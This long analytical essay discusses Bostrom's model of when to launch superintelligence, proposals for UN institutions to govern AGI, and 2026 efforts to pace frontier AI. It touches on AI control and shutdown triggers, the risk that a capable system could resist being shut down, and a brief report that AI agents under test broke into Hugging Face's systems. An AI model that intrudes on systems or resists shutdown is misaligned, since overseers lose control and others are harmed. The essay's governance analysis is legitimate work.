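Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). For *L*₁, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). The threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%.

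Bostrom's rule compares launching today only with never launching. A launch at a 97% risk of extinction might be better than never having superintelligence and still be far worse than a launch ten years later at 20%. Bostrom does not conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable, and he later told critics that he had not meant the rule to show this. He also says that the paper as a whole does not by itself support any particular policy.

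### How long to wait for a safer system

Waiting makes sense only if it reduces the risk. In the next version of the model, safety work cuts the risk by a constant fraction each year. At 10% a year, for example, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Meanwhile people go on dying at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch the death rate drops to *m*₁, which is 1/1,400. If *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, launching after *t* years gives an existing person the following expected number of years:

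*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

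Under the model, it is best to launch at once if the risk is already below this level. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and *p*\* is about 19%. The risk would fall to that level after 9.4 years. Another year of work would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but during that year about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have lived to benefit.

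The formula explains a pattern that at first looks odd. Both fast and slow progress favour an early launch. If safety work halves the risk every year, 3.9 years is long enough. If it removes only 1% of the risk a year, a world that starts at 50% should launch immediately, because too many people would die for too little improvement. The long waits come when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. At a starting risk of 99% and progress of 1% a year, the wait is 35.5 years. (The paper's table gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% at the same pace. This looks like a slip, since the formula gives about 31.)

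Several critics objected that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, and one thought that a larger number would make the model recommend an immediate launch in nearly every case. The figure greatly affects the go/no-go rule but has little effect on the timing. Replacing 1,400 years with a billion only shortens the wait in the main example from 9.4 years to 9.1. The rate of safety progress has a much larger effect, and nobody knows how to measure it. Bostrom's rates are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range of possibilities.

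### Discounting, quality of life and the value of extra years

Bostrom then makes the model's values more realistic one step at a time. The table gives the best waiting time for four combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress. Each row keeps the additions from the rows above it.

| What the model counts | Risk 20%, progress 10% | Risk 50%, progress 10% | Risk 50%, progress 50% | Risk 80%, progress 1% |
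|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 14.3 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 75.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 27.1 years |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 31.7 years |

A discount rate gives less weight to benefits that come later. At 3% a year, the distant centuries of a 1,400-year life are worth very little today, while the next few decades keep most of their value. People therefore have less to gain from the gamble and should wait longer.

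Better lives after the launch, by contrast, favor launching sooner, because waiting postpones an improvement as well as a longer life. This effect is limited, because once the future is attractive enough, the main concern is to reach it alive, and further improvement makes little difference to the best timing. With 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, it would be best to wait at any risk above about 34%, even if life afterwards were infinitely good. A large enough gap in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, since an impatient person will want the better life to start soon.

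The last row accounts for the fact that most people value a second thousand years of life less than the next ten. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom represents this with a standard function from economics, in which the value of *x* years is proportional to *x*^(1 − γ). He sets γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from research on how people value years of life. This raises the optimal wait in the main example from 6.7 years to 8.4, when the chance that launching kills everyone is still 20.6%.

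The values in the first three columns vary by only a few years, but those in the last range from 14 years to 76. The model therefore does not produce a stable date under the pessimistic view of AI, in which the danger is great and safety research is slow.

### Priority for the worse off

These averages hide a conflict between people's interests. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, someone with eight years left to live would launch at once, while someone with 60 years left would wait almost 13 years. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain than those who are comfortable.

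Many economists and philosophers think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and cannot wait. Although poor countries have younger populations, their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so poverty also favours an earlier launch.

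The conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On that view the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best date moves much later. He rejects it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even under present conditions, more than two-thirds of patients over 80 in one hospital study would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence that they would accept a large risk to their grandchildren to do so. Bostrom gives no figures for this part of the argument, so it can indicate whether the best date is earlier or later, but not by how many years.

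### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The model so far assumes that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady pace. A more elaborate version has two phases. In the first, AGI does not yet exist, and researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. In the second, a developer has AGI but delays deploying it at scale. Researchers can then test the real system in confinement, adjust it and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress early in this phase, followed by diminishing returns.

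In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about three and a half months, then 25% for a year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. The risk would fall by nearly half in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives, compared with only about 13% over the same length of time before it.

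The best pause after AGI arrives is then 3.6 months if today's risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50% and 4.9 years if it is 99%. Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can hasten the arrival of AGI. If today's risk is 20%, it would be best to have AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. The full launch would then come 3.7 years before AGI would have arrived by default. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AGI should be reached quickly and then launched slowly.

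The length of the pause would also depend on the death rate. If systems close to AGI made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the 4.9-year pause would shrink to 1.7 years, but the 1.3-year pause would stay the same. If medicine had already cut the death rate to the level that Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the 1.3-year pause would grow to 6.1 years.

A developer would not know the true risk either. In a further version of the model, the risk when AGI arrives could be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely, and the developer runs a test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In some other scenarios, testing allows an earlier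 launch because repeated passes are evidence that the risk is low. Deciding in advance how to respond to test results therefore makes more sense than fixing a launch date, although this works only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

### How a pause can do harm

Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make matters worse. A pause that came too early might look pointless and leave people less willing to pause when it mattered. Development might move to less careful companies or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, which would be harder for the public to oversee. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, creating what specialists call an overhang, which would make progress sudden and dangerous once the pause ended.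 A pause could also turn into a permanent ban, or require an enforcement system powerful enough to become a tyranny.

Of the possible kinds of pause, Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause would probably be short, since he puts the current lead at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but would bring more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. A worldwide prohibition, which the treaty proposals seek, might prevent a military race if inspectors could verify it, but would be the most likely to become permanent. He also mentions a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

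All of these dangers are plausible, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely each one is, and they cannot all happen together. For example, a pause that many developers evade is unlikely to end AI development permanently. He does not provide a similar list of the ways hurrying could go wrong, even though a race to AGI could also militarise the technology and put it in careless hands. His list of dangers from pausing is most useful to people designing a pause, who can try to avoid each failure, and it gives only weak support to the claim that pauses do more harm than good overall.

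In its basic form, Bostrom's model would not lead to endless delay, although some critics think it would because each generation could repeat the calculation and decide to wait a few more years. The model sets a level of risk at which to launch, and that level stays the same whoever does the calculation. Bostrom does think real institutions might procrastinate, for example if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting.

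### Counting future generations

Bostrom himself made a well-known argument for patience in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which considers what is lost by delaying technology from an impersonal point of view and finds that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If civilisation could last a billion years, one percentage point of that future is 10 million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one point would justify a delay of up to about 10 million years. In a later paper, quoted in Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million human lives.

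This does not mean that humanity should wait for ever, because something else could destroy it first. On the impersonal view, the timing formula measures the harm of a year's delay by the chance *h* that civilisation is permanently lost to some other cause, such as an engineered pandemic, instead of by the 2.5% of people who die that year. If superintelligence would remove that danger, humanity is most likely to survive if it launches superintelligence when the risk of doing so has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). If *h* is, for illustration, 0.1% a year, then with a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen below 1%, after about 38 years instead of nine.

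Other work on the impersonal question reaches similar conclusions. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also weighs the danger of deploying superintelligence against the protection it would give, and concludes that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. Selfish actors would accept more, so Binder warns that spreading safety techniques might sometimes increase existential risk, presumably because such actors would then find the risk worth taking. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. An overhang or a war could also make a late arrival more dangerous than an early one.

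The person-affecting and impersonal views disagree less about whether waiting is valuable than about how much life expectancy existing people should give up for it. In the main example, waiting 38 years instead of nine would reduce an existing person's expected remaining life from about 910 years to about 565, but it would also cut the risk of extinction by AI from 19% to 1%. Even 565 years is about 14 times the 40 years that people can expect now. One critic asked what would happen if people were prepared to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In this example, even that fairly small concern for the future would roughly double the wait, from nine years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

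### Consent and what people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced him, calls the acceleration of AI that the paper supports abhorrent. His first objection is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies, but readers may still take his conclusions as advice, and Häggström dreads policymakers doing so. In the online discussion, Bostrom told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one element of a more complex ethics, and said that philosophers routinely study such positions separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now.

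Studying one moral view at a time is fair, and the restriction appears in both the paper's subtitle and its abstract. But the surgery comparison and the advice about the harbour are memorable, and people will repeat them without mentioning the restriction. The remark about governments also proves less than it seems to, because voters may care much more about themselves than about their remote descendants and still care whether those descendants exist.

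That desire creates a difficulty even for someone who counts only existing people. The model measures the length and quality of their lives, but they also want other things, including for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, which he thinks roughly cancels out because old and young people care about each other. But that doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue. If fulfilling such wishes is part of what is good for people, extinction harms existing people beyond taking away their remaining years, and the acceptable risk is lower than the model implies.

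Häggström also objects that the paper does not discuss consent. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to weigh a thousand-year life against a large chance of being killed by AI in 2030. He grants that unanimous agreement would be too much to ask, but thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition for the most momentous action in history. The comparison with surgery strengthens his point, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission, and here one company could operate on eight billion patients at once. But consent does not always favour delay, because a long prohibition would also harm people who would rather take the risk, many of them old or dying. The need for consent is a good reason to make the decision publicly, but it does not settle what the decision should be.

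### The promise of a longer life

Other critics doubt that the benefits would arrive quickly and reach everyone, as the model assumes. But even if treatments took 20 years to reach people after a successful launch, the model's optimal risk level for launching would fall only from about 18.6% to 18.3%, because each year of waiting would still postpone the treatments by a year.

Unequal access matters more. If only a tenth of people received the treatments, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years, and the go/no-go rule would still allow a risk of up to 77%. Yet nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would benefit, which is a serious gap in a paper that argues partly from the interests of the poor.

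The model also assumes that failure means death. Some critics fear something worse, such as permanent servitude under AI systems or the people who control them. If failure were as bad as success is good, the wait in the main example would grow from 9.4 years to about 16.

Critics also complain that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. He agrees that such a breakthrough could postpone the best date considerably. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might be best to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people now alive would live to benefit from it. He replied to critics that progress has been slow so far, and that few people have signed up to have their bodies frozen in the hope of revival, which is another way to wait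 for superintelligence. Even so, anyone who takes the daily death toll seriously has reason to support faster research on ageing, because it would save lives directly and make a delay less harmful without risking extinction.

The case for slowing down once AGI exists is stronger than the case for hurrying to build it. If researchers can learn much more from a real AGI than from its predecessors, a pause at that stage is worthwhile on either moral view, though the impersonal view favours a longer one. Hurrying is much harder to defend to someone who cares about future generations, because they would see little value in reaching AGI sooner and might lose very valuable safety work by doing so.

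Even on Bostrom's own values, the case for speed depends on being able to pause once AGI exists. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, the optimal wait before launch in his single-phase model is 8.4 years. If competition made a pause impossible after AGI, that wait would have to come before it, and the right course would be to approach AGI slowly. A lead of a few months might be long enough for the first burst of safety progress in his scenario, but not for the further year he recommends at this level of risk.

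## Building institutions before AGI: the United Nations proposals

Bostrom's longer pauses would outlast any single company's lead, so rival companies and countries would have to agree to them, and someone would have to verify compliance. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, thinks the United Nations should create the institutions for this before AGI exists. His project has surveyed experts since 2023, and in 2025 he chaired a panel that drew up a plan for the UN General Assembly.

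### Glenn's case for urgency

In *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (Club of Rome, 2025), Glenn argues that humanity will have no control over a superintelligence, so it must shape one beforehand by regulating how AGI develops. He compares narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence to children, teenagers and adults. Parents decide what a small child eats and wears, have some say over a teenager and have none over an adult. He thinks people may face an intelligence greater than their own within five to ten years, and criticizes existing UN resolutions, national laws and treaties on AI for not dealing with AGI.

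His argument for starting now needs only two premises, that AGI might arrive this decade and that national and international systems take years to set up. In *Before AGI arrives* (2025), Vladimir Sucha similarly concludes that democracies have three to five years, ending in 2030, to establish effective governance.

Glenn takes hope from the Cold War, when a shared fear of the arms race led to agreements even though many people thought nuclear war was inevitable. But after seeing what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, governments still took 12 years to open the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Glenn is asking them to agree on AI sooner, and before anything comparable has happened.

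### The expert surveys

The Millennium Project began by listing the issues in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), which collects the views of 55 AI experts and public figures on 22 questions. Some gave interviews or written answers, while the project took the views of others from their online statements. In later writing, Glenn names Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among the 55, but inclusion does not mean that someone answered the questions or supports the project's conclusions.

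The next stage was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. A traditional Delphi does this in rounds, but the version in The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) stayed open from mid-November to the end of December 2023, and people could edit their answers at any time. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. The project recruited them through its own branches and contacts, so the results describe that group and not experts in general. *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the project's overview of its research, reports that 335 people assessed the proposals, but that figure seems to include about a hundred who answered no questions.

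Participants rated possible features of a UN agency that would certify how countries license AGI. Seventy per cent gave nine or ten out of ten to a way of switching off any system that broke the rules. Fifty-seven per cent rated compliance with a future UN convention that highly, and 56% the ability to adapt to changes in AGI. Only 39% did so for national licensing, although the agency's purpose would be to certify it. Software embedded in every AGI for continuous auditing came last, at 29%. Some participants pointed out that attackers could exploit an off switch, and that embedded software would do little about developers who ignored the law.

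The survey also asked about five models of global governance. The figures show how many participants rated each model's effectiveness as high or very high:

- a body of governments, companies, academics and non-governmental organisations, assisted by narrow AI systems (51%)
- a UN AGI agency that shares some functions with other UN bodies (47%)
- a decentralised AGI that nobody owns, much as nobody owns the internet (45%)
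- a treaty that puts the most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised computing centres (42%)
- a UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI (41%)

Only ten points separate the highest-rated governance model from the lowest, and a decentralised AGI scored about as well as a UN agency. The survey is therefore better evidence that participants wanted some form of governance than that they wanted Glenn's model.

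Its most useful part is a fairly detailed description of how licensing would work. A developer would have to prove in an independent audit that a system was safe before it received a national licence, and the UN agency would certify the country's licensing procedure. Inspectors would make unannounced visits, users would keep a log like an aircraft's flight recorder, and governments could cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders. Other recommendations are much less practical, including one that AGI should respect Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction. The questions about licensing covered only non-military systems, so an agency on this model would miss the military programmes that Bostrom fears a badly designed pause would encourage.

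### The four proposed bodies

In 2024 the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former presidents of the Assembly, called for an expert panel on AGI. Glenn chaired the panel, whose other eight members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In May 2025 the panel published its report and submitted it to the President of the General Assembly, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The report's Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), states that every member thought AGI might well be developed this decade.

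The panel wants the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI, which would consider four steps.

A global AGI observatory would track research and give member states early warning of dangers. It would need experts and access to information, but no power to punish anyone.

A certification system would identify good practice and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. The published report does not describe this system, because the paragraph under its heading repeats an earlier one about urgency. Glenn's slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (2025), add some detail. Certifiers would verify that a system was aligned with human values, under control, free of deception and securely developed. Nobody yet knows how to verify most of these properties in a very capable system, and the panel concedes that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing the worst risks with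 high confidence.

A framework convention would commit states to shared objectives and leave the details to later protocols. The panel suggests sorting systems into tiers of risk, with standards and licences for most and joint international research facilities for the most dangerous. It also suggests red lines that developers may not cross. Earlier framework conventions have led to binding protocols at very different speeds. The Montreal Protocol was in force by 1989, four years after states signed the ozone convention, but the Kyoto Protocol did not take effect until 2005, 13 years after they signed the climate convention.

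The last step is a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible. The panel mentions the IAEA as a possible model but thinks AGI would be far harder to govern than nuclear energy. It asks for the study to be done quickly, but serious negotiations on an agency could begin only after the study was finished.

In November 2025 Glenn said that all this, along with national licensing, should be done within three years. Progress has been slow. In September 2024 an open letter asked for the special session, as Mindplex reported in *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*. In May 2026 Glenn's slides for the former presidents, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), still listed a request for the session as an item for discussion.

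### The UN scientific panel

The UN has moved faster on scientific advice. In September 2024 its advisory body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), which recommended an international scientific panel. The General Assembly agreed the terms of the panel and of a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who chair the panel, presented its preliminary findings at a UN briefing shortly before the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026.

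This panel could do part of the work of Glenn's observatory, but it has other priorities. According to one of Glenn's slides from May 2026, Bengio said that the panel has no working group on AGI, although one group covers misaligned AI and related security issues. Most members worried more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power. Some resisted any discussion of losing control of AI because they considered it too hypothetical.

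In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The same day, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 initial signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

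The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

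The statement gives the idea of an agency much more political support than a panel of experts could, but it commits nobody to much. It directs its demand for mandatory testing at companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds.

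The United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based, did not sign. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea had not signed at the launch either, though other leaders can still do so. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the statement at once, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A day later President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, describes the rest of that week. Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls even though France had not signed, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Washington and Beijing then announced their own dialogue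 outside the UN.

### How long institutions take

The time it took to set up earlier institutions gives some idea of how long a new one would take. Lead times in the table start at the first official proposal.

| Institution or law | Proposal | Start | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2023 | 6 months |
| UN scientific panel on AI | September 2024 | First findings, July 2026 | 22 months |
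| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 at the earliest | 6 years 7 months |
| IAEA | December 1953 | Opened, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| IAEA inspections | December 1953 | First inspection rules, January 1961 | 7 years 1 month |
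| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months |

The fast cases had less to negotiate. Britain's institute began as a taskforce inside one government and needed no new law because companies voluntarily let it test their models. The UN scientific panel only gives advice, though even an advisory body can take longer. The UN's advisory body on AI, which recommended the panel, was proposed in 2020 but not created until October 2023. New York's law imposes duties on large AI developers, covering their safety plans and incident reporting, but only one state had to agree to it. Illinois has also passed a law requiring audits from 2028.

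An institution also needs time to become effective after it is founded. The IAEA opened less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but took another three and a half years to adopt its first inspection rules, which covered only small reactors. Legislators can also postpone a start date. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but were moved to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

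### The chance of being ready in time

An institution is ready in time if it starts operating before transformative AI arrives. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that transformative AI has arrived by date *t*. If building the institution begins at date *s* and takes *L* years, the probability that it is ready in time is 1 − *F*(*s* + *L*).

If work on a UN agency began with the Call in September 2026 and took as long as the founding of the IAEA, the agency would open in April 2030. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 has its median in 2030, which would give the agency about a 50% chance of opening in time. Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by early 2029 and a 20% chance by early 2031. Linear interpolation puts the chance at about 15% by April 2030, which would give the agency about an 85% chance of opening in time.

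The next table repeats the calculation for other lead times, again with straight lines between the published points.

| If the institution takes as long as | It is ready in | Chance on Kokotajlo's forecast | Chance on Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN scientific panel | July 2028 | 77% | 92% |
| The founding of the IAEA | April 2030 | 50% | 85% |
| The IAEA's first inspection rules | October 2033 | 35% | 69% |
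| The Non-Proliferation Treaty | February 2038 | 23% | 52% |

These figures are rough. Kokotajlo and Ord forecast different events. Kokotajlo's group has since moved its dates earlier, which would lower the figures in his column, but neither event had happened by September 2026, which raises every figure slightly.

The calculation supports Glenn's call for an early start. For an institution due between 2029 and 2033, each year of delay lowers the chance that it will be ready in time by about nine percentage points on Kokotajlo's forecast and four or five on Ord's. Halving the lead time from about seven years to three and a half would raise that chance by roughly 15 points on either forecast. It would therefore be worth accepting a less legally perfect agency if it could start inspecting in 2030.

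But political agreement could easily be a bigger obstacle than time, because an agency that was ready could still have no effect if the United States and China rejected its inspections. Suppose there were a one in four chance of them accepting. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the agency would have a 50% chance of being ready but only about a 12% chance of being both ready and accepted. On Ord's, those chances would be 85% and about 21%.

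### Rules for the wrong technology

Starting early also means writing rules before anyone knows what AGI will look like. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026). Governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Analysts at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worry in *The closing window for AI governance* that the EU's AI Act may be premature. The Act took more than three years to pass, will be hard to amend and could commit European institutions to an approach that doesn't match how AI develops.

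The Act's history partly confirms this worry. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared the following year. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and the rules took effect in August 2025. Although the first draft was aimed at the wrong technology, the EU probably regulated general-purpose models sooner than it would have if it had started drafting in 2023.

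The same analysts would put more technical experts inside governments, speed up the procedures for revising rules and improve forecasting. These measures suit Glenn's observatory and his framework convention, which could add protocols as AI changes. Legislators could also write rules that expire unless renewed, an option MacAskill favours for institutions created in this period. But governments that can tighten a rule quickly can usually weaken it just as quickly under pressure from companies.

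The objection applies most strongly to detailed technical requirements, such as software that must be embedded in every AGI, and only weakly to an observatory, which would be useful whatever form AGI took.

### Capture

One participant in the Delphi survey asked who would regulate the regulators. AI companies have the most money and expertise, so they could dominate a body meant to restrain them. Bengio reportedly said that members of the UN scientific panel with ties to industry resisted discussing loss of control, which gives this fear some support. But ordinary academics also resisted, presumably because they found the evidence thin or other harms more pressing, so their resistance was not a sign of industry capture.

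Campaigners for strict rules can also gain influence. The Future of Life Institute helped to fund the first of the Millennium Project's surveys, and José Villalobos, a member of Glenn's expert panel, leads the institute's work on a draft UN treaty. These ties and the panel's uniform view of timelines give sceptical governments an easy reason to dismiss the panel, even if it is right. A future observatory would be more persuasive if some of its members expected AGI late and if it took no money from the companies or their opponents.

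### Enforcement without the leading powers

Some of the Delphi participants doubted that the UN could enforce anything. They said it had not stopped nuclear proliferation or the laying of landmines, and could not make states keep their pledges on greenhouse gases. But nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Alliances and national export controls are part of the reason, but inspections also made cheating harder.

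AI is harder to inspect than uranium, which IAEA inspectors can weigh. The Centre for Future Generations points out that satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what software it is running. An AI inspector would need access to the building, the chips or the code. The proposal to put the most powerful chips in supervised centres would solve much of this problem, but it would require governments and companies to give up control of their most valuable equipment.

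The absence of the United States and China is a more serious weakness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived for more than two decades without France and China, two nuclear powers that joined only in 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the most weapons, had drafted the treaty together. The supporters of the Call are trying to build an agency without either of the leading AI powers.

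The signatories have some power because they govern large markets, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only manufacturer of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Aguirre wants every country to license AI systems, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch would also start with domestic action. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* ("Heads of state demand strict control of advanced AI"), he objects that a global agreement will take years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He thinks the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European rules and laws against computer intrusion, with prison sentences or fines in the billions.

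The lead times support Spielkamp on what should come first. A UN agency could still be useful, since the agency in the Delphi survey would depend on national licensing, and national authorities with some years of experience would have procedures for it to certify. Denying market access would also do little to restrain a military project, or a company that kept its best models for its own research.

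### Preparing for an emergency

The futurist David Wood supports Glenn's panel but has long doubted that the General Assembly will pay enough attention (*Governance of the transition to AGI*, dw2 blog, 2025). The Centre for Future Generations thinks serious cooperation may become possible only after an incident bad enough to force political leaders to act. If so, early work is valuable largely because it gives those leaders something ready to adopt.

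The Chernobyl disaster shows how quickly states can act under those conditions. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Exactly five months later, states adopted a convention that required them to notify one another of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force in October. They already had an agency in which to negotiate, the IAEA, which had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before.

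Governments could prepare for AI in a similar way by agreeing on what counts as a serious incident, who may call an emergency meeting and which temporary powers states would use, such as an order to suspend large training runs. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) observes that the planned channel between Washington and Beijing still has no definition of a serious incident, so neither side knows when to use it. Glenn's slides offer a possible trigger, credited to the head of Microsoft AI, who would shut down a system that could improve itself, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement.

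A trigger that requires all four conditions may come too late, because a system that meets them might already be able to resist. Lower thresholds would be safer but would cause more false alarms. Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies, so each would need a fixed term and a vote to extend it. The Chernobyl convention was exceptionally fast but still took six months to become binding, so states would have to ratify any powers meant for an intelligence explosion before one begins.

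## Buying time: the 2026 effort to pace frontier development

A UN agency could take years to set up, whereas AI companies can change their own speed within weeks. During 2026, many of their leaders and staff came to support pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development so that safety work and public institutions can keep up. Unlike a pause, pacing lets companies keep training models, and unlike a prohibition, it puts no level of capability permanently off limits. The main difficulty is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

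### Why no company slows down alone

Suppose two leading companies, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or continue. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B continues, A scores 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing down. If B slows down, A scores 4 by continuing, because it wins the market, and 3 by slowing down. A therefore continues whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

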